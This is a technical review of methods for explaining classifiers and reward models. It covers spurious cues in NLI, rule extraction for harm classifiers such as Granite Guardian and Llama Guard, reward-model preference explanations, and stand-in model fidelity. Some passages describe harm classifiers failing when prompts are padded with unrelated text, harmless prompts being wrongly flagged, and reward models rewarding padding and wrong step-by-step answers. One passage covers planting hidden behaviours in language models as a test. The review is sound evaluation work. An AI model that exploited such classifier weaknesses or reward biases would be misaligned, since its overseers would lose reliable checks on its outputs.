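The program keeps the first $k$ results, a cutoff meant to limit the expected share of false discoveries among them to 5%. A cue has to pass on 3,500 pairs and again on the other 1,500, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 each time. The program then ranks the cues that pass by a combination of their odds ratio, how much of the label they cover and how well they predict it. It drops cues that largely overlap with a better one and keeps the top ten.

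### Testing whether the model relies on a cue

UNMASK first tests the model on pairs that contain the cue but don't have the label associated with it, such as the 139 pairs above. If the model wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often on these than on pairs without negation, the cue goes on to the next stage. Passing this screen doesn't establish that the model uses the cue, because pairs with negation might be harder. All ten MNLI cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

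The main test edits the text:

1. Choose pairs that have both the cue and its usual label.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite each pair to remove the cue while keeping the correct label.
3. Rerun the code to check that the cue has gone.
4. Have the second language model label the new pair without knowing what the label should be. If it disagrees, return the edit to GPT-4o with feedback.
5. Run the classifier on both versions and subtract.

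For pair $j$ and label $y$, the shift is

$$\Delta p_j=p(y\mid \text{edited pair}_j)-p(y\mid \text{original pair}_j)$$

UNMASK counts a cue as confirmed if the average shift is a drop of more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each, and every verdict was the same in all three runs.

| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift (points) | Confirmed for |
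|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
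| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise; "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise; "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
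| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The shifts appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three cues confirmed only for BERT.

The odds ratios predict the shifts poorly. The cue with the largest shift is having more than two shared words. It appears in 89% of entailments but also in about 69% of other pairs, so only 39% of the pairs with this cue are entailments.

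Ravuru and Srivastava treat the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the cue. The principle is right, but the row is weak evidence for it. The odds ratio of 10 rests on about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. The average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the confirmed cues, and with only 27 edited pairs the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. They argue that the small effect is consistent with no reliance, but it is just as consistent with reliance that the test was too small to detect.

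### BERT and RoBERTa

The ten cues cover about three ideas: word overlap, negative or absolute words, and length. BERT and RoBERTa both rely on a version of each, so comparing nine confirmed cues with six exaggerates the difference between them. For example, any hypothesis containing "no" or "none" also has the broader negation cue, which Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed for RoBERTa.

Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa immune to the three cues confirmed only for BERT. Its average shift was close to zero for the cue with "no" or "none". For the other two cues, the p-values were 0.10 and 0.17, on 75 and 47 pairs, which is much weaker evidence of no effect. Since both models received the same edits, a better test would subtract one model's shift from the other's on each pair, but they don't report one.

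They describe the contrast as a difference between architectures. However, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT. Before it was trained on MNLI, RoBERTa had learned from about ten times as much general text as BERT. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74.1%.

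Tu and colleagues trace the advantage to rare counterexamples. MNLI's training data include 727 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. When the researchers removed the non-entailed pairs with the most overlap, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause such a drop. Pretraining on a larger amount of general text seems to help a model learn from a few exceptions, so two models fine-tuned on the same data can rely on the same association to different degrees.

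Some of the difference in UNMASK may also come from the training settings. Ravuru and Srivastava trained both models for up to five passes through MNLI, using batches of 1,024 pairs for BERT and 450 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa could receive more than twice as many updates. BERT's learning rate was set to rise for the first 2,000 updates, but five passes provide only about 1,900. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS kept improving long after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off, so BERT might have relied less on the cues with more training.

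Both models are old. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the answers of newer large language models depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event and whether negation gives them opposite polarity. The models' answers largely fitted this account. A model that worked this way would use "not" as a valid cue.

### What else an edit changes

Ravuru and Srivastava show that their rewriting changed the model's output. They say their edits establish causal dependence, but the rewriting may have changed more than the cue. In one example, the premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis says that neither may because no one knows the style. GPT-4o took "all" out of the premise twice and rewrote the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" use a style that is "unknown". This removed four cues at once. It also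 left the negation in place, because the list of 21 words includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats the two words alike, the measured shift understates how much BERT relies on negation.

Other side effects would make the classifier seem to rely on a cue more than it does. A reviewer checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found five that no longer clearly fit the original label, for instance because the edit softened "never" to "rarely". All five were borderline, and a lenient reader would accept them. But if a tenth of all edits made the correct label less certain, and the classifier rightly lowered its probability by 50 points on each, the average would fall by 5 points without any reliance on the cue. That drop is above UNMASK's threshold and more than half of the 7.9 points for negation.

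The original pairs also came from MNLI's training set, so the classifier had already been trained on those exact sentences and labels, and any rewording might make it less confident. RoBERTa's near-zero shift for one cue suggests that rewording doesn't always have this effect. Equally large edits that left the cue alone would show how much rewording itself usually lowers confidence.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a partial remedy. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and want to know how an attribute such as length affects the score. A language model that rewrites a response tends to tidy it up as well, so they rewrite it twice. To measure the effect of an attribute on a text $x$ that has it, they compute

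$$\delta=R\big(\text{attribute restored to the rewrite}\big)-R\big(\text{rewrite of }x\text{ without it}\big)$$

where $R$ is the score. Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so the tidying should cancel out. To test this, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which ought to be about zero. Rewriting once also fixed the errors, which made an initial vowel look harmful. Rewriting twice gave an estimate near zero however many errors they added.

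UNMASK could do the same by putting the negation back into each edited hypothesis. The method relies on the side effects being similar in both directions and simply adding to the score, so it would account for general rewording but not for a change in meaning that happens only when negation is removed.

### Removing one cue at a time

By default, when an input has several cues for a label, UNMASK removes them together and attributes the whole shift in the output to each one. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on what a single cue contributes. The bound assumes that everything the edit removes pushes the output in the same direction. On MNLI, the cues can't always be separated, because any edit that removes every listed negative word from a hypothesis also removes the narrower cue that needs "no" or "none".

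A stricter test, which removes one cue and keeps the others, was run only on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. UNMASK had found ten cues for toxicity in this dataset, including religious words, racial terms, frequent use of "you" and insults such as "idiot". Joint removal confirmed all ten for both models, and the drop in BERT's probability of "toxic" ranged from 24 points for interjections to 67 for insults. For BERT, the single-cue test confirmed every cue except interjections, which had a p-value of 0.068. So most of the cues were confirmed without relying on joint removal, at least for this dataset. But the changes in probability from removing single cues weren't published, and each could be much smaller than the change from joint removal. Four of the ten cues also involve the words "black" and "white", which makes them hard to separate.

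### Why no sentiment cue was confirmed

In each of two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the search again found ten cues, such as "superb" for positive reviews and "stupid" for negative ones. The average odds ratios were about 5. Thirteen of the 20 cues had enough examples to test on BERT, and the tests confirmed none of them. The average shift was a drop of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

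Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are what the task measures, whereas they consider overlap and negation logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. But negation isn't independent of that. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that a model shouldn't decide on the negation word alone but can't find the right label without it. Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation also fits badly with CivilComments, where insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic but had the biggest shift of all.

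A simpler explanation is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment. If GPT-4o replaces "superb" with other praise, the classifier's output should hardly change, even if deleting the praise would change it a lot. IMDB reviews also average 231 words, so one word rarely determines the classification. The test shows only that BERT doesn't need those particular words when the rest of the review conveys the same opinion, not that the models have learned to ignore them, as Ravuru and Srivastava say. Under this report's definition, BERT may well rely on those words.

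### Using the cues to repair the classifier

If UNMASK has found the right cues, training a classifier not to use them should improve its accuracy on HANS. One method, product of experts, trains the classifier alongside a small model that is given only the cues. It combines their predictions during training, so the classifier gains little by learning what the cues already predict. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%, and a version with extra weighting reached 65.0%, with a drop of about a point on MNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

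A repair can evidently work without identifying the cue that caused the problem, so the improvement, though real, is weaker evidence about the cues than it seems. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the ten most informative single words, chosen by counting, and BERT reached 60.5% in one training run. Single words can't represent overlap between two sentences, yet using them raised accuracy from 9.5% to about 40% on the HANS pairs where the basic overlap rule fails. UNMASK's cues raised it to 54%.

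The measured shifts are also a poor indicator of whether a repair works. Retraining only BERT's last layer, on data balanced so that each cue was equally common with every label, reduced the shifts by 62% but didn't improve accuracy on HANS. Product of experts improved accuracy on HANS, although it reduced the shifts by only 52% on average.

On CivilComments, retraining the last layer worked best. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, with comments grouped by the identity they mention and whether they are toxic. An earlier study reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. Leaving out the interjection cue, which had failed the single-cue test, accounted for 1.2 points of the gain, less than the variation between training runs.

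### Cues that nobody proposes

UNMASK can test only cues that GPT-4o suggests and that a line of code can express, which rules out most cues of topic or style. CivilComments labels eight identities that comments might mention, and UNMASK's search found words for six of them but missed "male" and "female".

Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK independently rediscovered the known shortcuts in MNLI. But the instructions to GPT-4o mentioned word overlap and length ratios as examples of things the code could check, and GPT-4o's training data probably included discussions of MNLI's flaws. When the researchers repeated the search with another language model, its suggestions included nine of the original ten cues. This shows that the search is repeatable, but two language models trained on the same papers could easily miss the same cue.

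A dataset with no published flaws would be a better test of the search. The closest Ravuru and Srivastava come to one is RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses for evaluating reward models. Among prompts that test whether a model stays on topic, responses of more than 300 words were more often rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In mathematics, responses were more often preferred if they offered to help solve the problem step by step (odds ratio 22.7). In the part that tests precise instruction-following, one of six in the collection, none of 95 candidate cues passed. Ravuru and Srivastava ran no reward model here, so the results describe which responses the benchmark labels as preferred, although they say the search recovered known biases of reward models. Some of the benchmark's preferences are probably sound, such as the one for refusing certain requests for personal information.

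## Plain-language rules for harm classifiers and reward models

Many cues that UNMASK can't express in code, such as a request for help with a crime, are easy to describe in English. Some recent methods therefore write the whole global explanation as rules in plain language. They build on older work that used rules with exact conditions.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which fits a decision tree to a neural network. An ordinary tree runs short of examples as it branches. TREPAN makes up more inputs that satisfy the conditions on a branch, and runs the network to label them. It always extends the tree at the node where

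$$\text{share of inputs reaching the node}\times(1-\text{fidelity at the node})$$

is largest. On four datasets, trees with at most 15 branching points agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. On heart-disease data, the tree was also right about 81.8% of patients, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary tree trained on the true labels. One weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature of a made-up input separately, so it can produce the kind of impossible cases that distort partial dependence plots.

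Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, extracted if-then rules from a network that sorted newsgroup posts into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography. The rules matched the network's classifications with an average F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.80. For electronics, the F-score was 0.75. The network had given the same label to 89% of the posts that the rules labeled electronics, but the rules found only 64% of the posts that the network put in that class. These figures are probably optimistic, because Sushil and colleagues kept the best of many runs and apparently scored the rules on the posts used to fit them.

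Some rules were simple, such as classifying a post as electronics if it contained "circuit". Another applied to posts that contained "used" but none of eight other words, including "people", "key" and "medication". Rule sets with almost the same F-score had only 50% to 79% of their rules in common, yet they classified 94% to 97% of posts identically. A reader could therefore see quite different rules depending on which run the researchers kept.

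Word rules suited that network because it received only weighted word counts. A language model also uses word order and context, so "kill" can count towards harm in one prompt but not in a question about stopping a computer process. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), the XSTest prompts check whether models refuse harmless questions because they contain a word associated with something harmful. Word rules can also miss harmful requests that use none of the listed words.

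### From reasons for single prompts to general rules

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, October 2025) introduced GloVE, a method for explaining harm classifiers. These are language models that screen what users type and what chatbots answer. The researchers tested GloVE on Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. The IBM model outputs "Yes" for unsafe text and "No" for safe text, with a confidence score (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, *Granite Guardian*, 2024).

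GloVE starts from local explanations made by a companion method, CLoVE. One of Gajcin and colleagues' examples is the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a classifier wrongly labelled harmful. CLoVE handles it like this:

1. A separate language model gives reasons for calling the question harmful and reasons for calling it harmless, then condenses them into short concepts.
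2. LIME finds the words that pushed the classifier towards each label. Here, "cut off" counted towards harmful, while "fish" and "cooking" counted towards harmless.
3. Another call to a language model checks each concept against the words for its label and discards unsupported concepts.
4. The program joins what remains: harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite a culinary context and a genuine inquiry.

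Harm classifiers often output only a label, so the reasons come from a separate model. These reasons are guesses about the classifier, and the only safeguard against bad ones is the word check, which is fairly loose. "Culinary context" clearly fits "fish" and "cooking", but it is hard to see how those two words support "genuine inquiry". Gajcin and colleagues say CLoVE verifies that its concepts are enough to flip the classifier's decision. However, although LIME deletes words and reruns the classifier, no step removes a concept from the prompt to see whether the label changes.

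GloVE then condenses thousands of such explanations:

1. Put all the concepts in a graph, and link each concept to the opposing concepts from the same explanation.
2. Find a cluster of concepts with similar meanings that support the same label.
3. Have a language model propose several names for the cluster.
4. Use FactReasoner, a program that estimates whether one statement follows from another, to choose the name that follows from the most concepts.
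5. Replace those concepts with the name, keep their links, and repeat.
6. Turn each remaining concept and its links into a rule, such as "harmful if violent acts, despite a culinary context".

The fourth step prevents names that don't cover their members, but it doesn't penalize names that are too broad. "Cutting off heads" implies both "violent acts" and "potentially upsetting content", and many other concepts also imply the second. The procedure will tend to select the vaguer of two such names.

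Oddly, a rule with a "despite" part applies only if both its main concept and at least one of the opposing concepts are present. A rule about making weapons despite a video-game setting therefore doesn't cover a plain request to make a weapon, which needs its own rule.

### Fidelity and the share of harmful prompts

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that collects locally important words and fits a decision tree to them. The table shows how often each method agreed with each classifier.

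| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: word rules | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: word rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

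For Granite Guardian, GloVE averages 0.85 and the word rules 0.52. For Llama Guard, GloVE averages 0.78 and the word rules 0.80, and GloVE does better on only one of the seven datasets. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that GloVE outperforms the baseline, which is fair for Granite Guardian but not for Llama Guard.

The highest scores are the least informative. *WildGuard* (2024) describes HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests as collections of harmful prompts, so a student that always answers "harmful" agrees with the classifier on every prompt the classifier labels correctly.

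In the published results for SimpleSafetyTests, the word rules' flagging rate was 78 percentage points lower than Granite Guardian's, and the two disagreed on 78% of the prompts. Every disagreement must therefore have been a prompt that Granite Guardian flagged and the rules missed. Together with the rules' F-score of 0.35, this implies that Granite Guardian flagged about 99% of the prompts. Always answering "harmful" would have had an F-score of about 0.99, higher than GloVE's 0.95.

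The word rules for Llama Guard may have simply labeled every prompt harmful. On HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, they flagged one percentage point more prompts than Llama Guard did and disagreed with it on 1% of them. Labeling every prompt harmful would produce the same result if Llama Guard missed 1% of the prompts.

Llama Guard labelled most BeaverTails items "harmless". The word rules agreed with it 73% of the time but had an F-score of only 0.16. If that score refers to the harmful class, as is usual, the rules and Llama Guard both labelled only about 3% of items "harmful" and about 70% "harmless". Always answering "harmless" would therefore have matched Llama Guard at least 70% of the time, so GloVE's 73% agreement is a small gain at best. GloVE did identify far more of the harmful items than the word rules, with an F-score of 0.70.

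The best evidence for GloVE comes from Granite Guardian's labels on OpenAIMod and SafeRLHF. By the same kind of calculation, Granite Guardian gave the more common label to at most about 70% of OpenAIMod and 75% of SafeRLHF. GloVE's scores of 0.83 and 0.84 are well above those shares.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. When Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE without its check on cluster names, they also reported new scores for the full method, which differ from those in the table by up to nine points. Removing the check lowered agreement with Granite Guardian on six of the seven datasets. The effect for Llama Guard was mixed. Agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.32 on SafeRLHF but rose from 0.56 to 0.73 on OpenAIMod.

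### Reworded prompts and human readers

Gajcin and colleagues also altered 100 items from each of five datasets by surrounding the text with unrelated material, expanding it or replacing words with synonyms. They then measured how far accuracy against the true labels fell. The accuracy of GloVE's rules never fell by much more than 10 points, even when a classifier's did. With unrelated text around the OpenAIMod prompts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4.

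They count this in GloVE's favour, but an explanation of a classifier should reproduce its failures. The rules and Granite Guardian were about equally accurate on the original prompts. After the rewording, their accuracies differed by about 32 points, so they must have disagreed on at least about a third of the prompts, compared with 17% before. The rules missed a weakness that matters to anyone relying on Granite Guardian. Simple changes to spacing, capitals, punctuation and word order mostly had small effects on both.

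(On XSTest, every one of these changes in accuracy is exactly zero, for both classifiers and for their rules. That is so unlikely that something probably went wrong with the XSTest labels. The fidelity scores don't use those labels.)

In a user study, 18 IBM employees saw either GloVE's rules or the word rules, then predicted a classifier's labels for ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with word rules, a difference of about two predictions out of 90 per group if the groups were equal in size. No group worked without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either kind of rule helped. People who saw GloVE's rules were more satisfied on every measure, but the difference was significant only for perceived usefulness (p = 0.04), and one significant result among several measures could easily be due to chance. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants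 struggled to understand the rules.

### Reward models

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number for how good the response is. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the usual method treats the probability that $y_1$ is better as

$$P(y_1\text{ better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

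where $r$ is the reward. A lead of one point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that get high rewards. If the reward model favours padding, the chatbot learns to pad. A reward model isn't itself a classifier, but it becomes one when it chooses the better of two responses, so the same kinds of explanation apply.

In September 2026, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain these choices in words. The training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o looks at pairs of responses and suggests behaviours that might explain why the reward model preferred one of them, and a smaller model learns to make similar suggestions. The second stage uses the reward model itself to check them:

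1. The smaller model proposes several behaviours for a new pair, such as "answers the question directly before adding context".
2. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both edited responses.
4. A behaviour passes if adding it raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward.
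5. Further training makes the explainer more likely to propose behaviours that pass and less likely to propose those that fail.

After training, the explainer needs no edits to explain a new pair.

One example shows why such explanations are useful. The prompt was to solve $2v-24+26=0$, whose solution is $v=-1$. A response that worked through the problem in steps and got 24 received a reward of 4.8, while one that just stated 4 received 2.4. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its reward by 3.6, and adding steps to the second raised its reward by 1.3. The reward model evidently rewards visible steps even when they lead to a wrong answer.

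Other edits are harder to interpret. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring response rambled and partly suggested that cattle have wings. To make it answer directly, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also made the response clearer and more correct, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from putting the answer first.

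RATE, described earlier, deals with side effects by rewriting every text twice. He et al. instead compare edited texts with the originals, but they get some protection by requiring success both when a behaviour is added and when it is removed. If editing generally improves a text, the "add" test becomes too easy to pass, but the "remove" test becomes harder.

Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. More than half of the trained explainer's suggestions therefore failed at least one test, even though the tests are lenient and count a change of any size in the right direction.

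### One hundred pairs and fifteen preferences

To get a global explanation of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 100 new pairs of responses. A program grouped similar behaviours, one language model summarised each group, and another merged the summaries and dropped those that were too specific. This left 15 general preferences. According to the list, the model favours:

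- direct answers without digressions
- ordered steps and visible structure
- friendly, validating language
- a closing restatement of the main point
- background and wider implications beyond the question
- sometimes, a stated level of confidence
- sometimes, extra explanation that adds little information.

The list is easy to read and gives a developer plenty to investigate, but it is much less useful for prediction. It includes a preference for responses without digressions and also a preference for responses that go beyond the question. Both may be true for different prompts, but the list doesn't identify those prompts or show which preference prevails when the two conflict.

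The 15 preferences have no weights, and He and colleagues report no fidelity score for the list as a whole. A simple test would be to give the list to a person or a language model and count how often they predict the reward model's choice on new pairs. He and colleagues ran a test like this only for explanations of single pairs. A language model used each explanation to choose between the two responses it was based on, and its choice matched the reward model's 82% to 92% of the time.

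*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, by Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, explains preferences with weighted concepts. A language model finds concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected responses, and a regression then relates those concepts to the preferences of people, reward models or language-model judges. This resembles the linear models of judges described earlier, except that a language model supplies the cues.

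He and colleagues also looked for undesirable preferences by taking pairs where the reward model disagreed with people and keeping the behaviours that passed both tests. They found six for RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's details back to them. They then trained the reward model to prefer good responses over worse ones with these features. Its score on a benchmark that tests for features like these rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered preferences account for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

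### A reward model with readable weights

An alternative is to build the reward model so that its last step is already a weighted sum. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Their reward is

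$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the end of the response and $w_i$ is its weight. In their largest model, $M$ is about 65,000, but no more than 192 features are active for any one response.

These weights are part of the reward model itself, not a student trained to imitate it, so fidelity is not a concern. Doubling $w_i$ when feature $i$ is active changes the reward by exactly $w_iz_i$. Readability also didn't reduce accuracy here. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional reward model of its day and 72.3 for GPT-4.1.

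The feature names are much less exact than the weights. GPT-4o wrote them from passages in which each feature was active. It linked one feature with a positive weight to communication, privacy and ethics, but one of the three passages shown for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature with a negative weight, named "Derogatory and offensive", was active on a mild joke about sausages and on advice to live frugally and use aliases. A reader who trusted those names would misunderstand what the model rewards, even though every weight is correct.

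To show that the features give control over the model, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards for good responses to safety prompts rose, while other rewards hardly changed. Changing the weight can only affect rewards for responses in which the feature is active, so the test mainly shows where that feature is active. It doesn't show which words in a response activate the feature, because the text passes through half of a language model before the features are computed.

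### Deciding whether a rule applies

Rules in English can cover cases that word lists miss. "Culinary context" fits a question about gutting a trout even if the question contains neither "fish" nor "cooking". The "despite" part of a rule can also suggest a fix. For example, if a classifier keeps flagging recipes, its developers can add an exception for cooking.

The drawback of plain-language rules is that someone has to decide whether each one applies. Any program can check whether a post contains "circuit", but recognizing "violent acts" or "friendly framing" requires judgement, and with thousands of texts that usually means using another language model. A fidelity score then measures the rules and their interpreter together. Suppose the only rule were "harmful if the request could hurt someone". A capable language model applying it would probably agree with Granite Guardian most of the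 time, because both are reasonably good at recognizing harmful requests. The score would be high even though we would learn almost nothing specific to Granite Guardian from the rule.

As controls, the same interpreter could label the texts without any rules and with rules extracted from a different classifier. Only higher agreement than in both controls would be evidence that the rules describe the original classifier.

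Some of the vagueness comes from the classifiers themselves. Padhi and colleagues' annotators had to mark a prompt unsafe if it fell into one of six categories or was unsafe by common sense. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaking in responses to 0.89 for unethical behaviour in prompts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* lists ambiguous policies as one reason annotators disagree. Granite Guardian's definition of harm covers the question "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?", although the phone might belong to the person asking. A precise rule might misrepresent a classifier trained on such labels, but a vague rule leaves readers unsure how the classifier will classify other questions about phones.

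Nobody knows the true rules of Granite Guardian or RM-Mistral-7B, so no one can check directly whether a method has found them. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by planting rules. These were hidden instructions for language models to change how they explained a topic under certain conditions, for example if the topic was controversial. The models also rated each topic on 11 scales, such as controversy and technical difficulty, so the extraction methods could use numbers instead of text. Across 14 planted rules, RuleFit, an established method, ranked the right rule first about 31% of the time on average, and Sovrano's own method did so about 57% of the time. Both did worse as the rules became more complicated, and RuleFit often missed rules with more than one condition. GloVE's "because–despite" rules always have at least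 two conditions, and planting such rules would be a good way to test whether GloVE can recover them.

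## Stand-in models that agree on answers and differ on reasons

Two capable language models can give the same answers to most questions but reach them differently, which matters when researchers study one as a stand-in for the other. Researchers often study smaller models that anyone can download, because companies rarely let outsiders inspect the internals of their most widely used models and running thousands of altered inputs through those models is expensive. A student is also a stand-in, since people read its weights to learn about its teacher. Researchers can easily check whether a stand-in's outputs match the original's, but checking whether the reasons match is much harder.

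### Prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity

In June 2026, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. The models had to answer "true" or "false", and their scores were the log-odds

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x)$$

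which are positive when a model favours "true". For a stand-in $S$ and a target $T$, prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between their log-odds across all the questions:

$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_S,\ \ell_T)$$

To measure reasons, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and ran the models again. The attribution of sentence $i$ is the resulting change, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' attributions:

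$$\Delta\ell(x,i)=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without }i),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\ \Delta\ell_T)$$

For example, if deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1, the sentence's attribution is 2. The data included 27,516 deletions, some of which removed the question or part of the instructions.

A squared correlation ignores differences in scale, unlike the R-squared used for students. Ignoring scale makes sense here because the log-odds of GPT-4.1 could exceed 30, while those of the smallest Llama model stayed below 10.

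Across the 55 pairs of models, the median agreement was 0.72 on predictions and 0.45 on attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median agreement on attributions fell to 0.17.

Random variation explains little of the disagreement about sentences. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and calculated that if noise were the only source of disagreement, any pair would have an attribution fidelity of at least 0.91. They also estimated how much two models could agree without responding to what a sentence says. For instance, deleting the question pushes almost any model away from its answer. Such effects account for about 0.18 of the 0.45. When only sentences from the passage are deleted, they account for just 0.02 of 0.40, so the 0.40 is the better measure of whether two models use the same evidence.

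Results for the closed models are somewhat less certain because their providers report probabilities for only the 19 most likely first words of an answer. When a model gave "true" a probability close to 1, "false" could be missing from the list, and the researchers had to exclude that case. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, this typically removed about a quarter of the deletions, mostly ones where a model gave one answer a very high probability.

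### Separating the true answers from the false ones

Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o had a prediction fidelity of 0.66. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, it fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. Both models usually give positive log-odds when the answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false", and this alone produces a high correlation.

A toy example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two models have average log-odds of 2 on the true questions and −2 on the false ones, with equal numbers of each. Within each group, their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the two models' variations are completely unrelated. Over all the questions, each model's variance is $2^2+1=5$ and their covariance is $2^2=4$, so

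$$r^2=\left(\frac45\right)^2=0.64$$

The stand-in models agree only on the answers, yet their prediction fidelity is almost as high as that of Llama and GPT-4o. Attributions don't get the same boost, because each one compares a question with an altered version of the same question, which cancels the average difference between true and false questions.

The two kinds of fidelity are therefore hard to compare directly. The medians over all pairs depend heavily on which questions the researchers include:

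| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is true | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is false | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models correct | 0.88 | 0.59 | 55 of 55 |
| Both models correct, answer is true | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models correct, answer is false | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

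The gap clearly reverses when all the questions have the same correct answer and both models get them right. Among such questions, the log-odds differ only in how confident the models are, and models don't agree much about that. (The selection also cuts off part of the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation.)

So the fall from 0.72 to 0.45 doesn't by itself show that models agree more about answers than about reasons. The attribution fidelity is better evidence that their reasons differ, because the models' attributions share only about half their variation even when both models are right.

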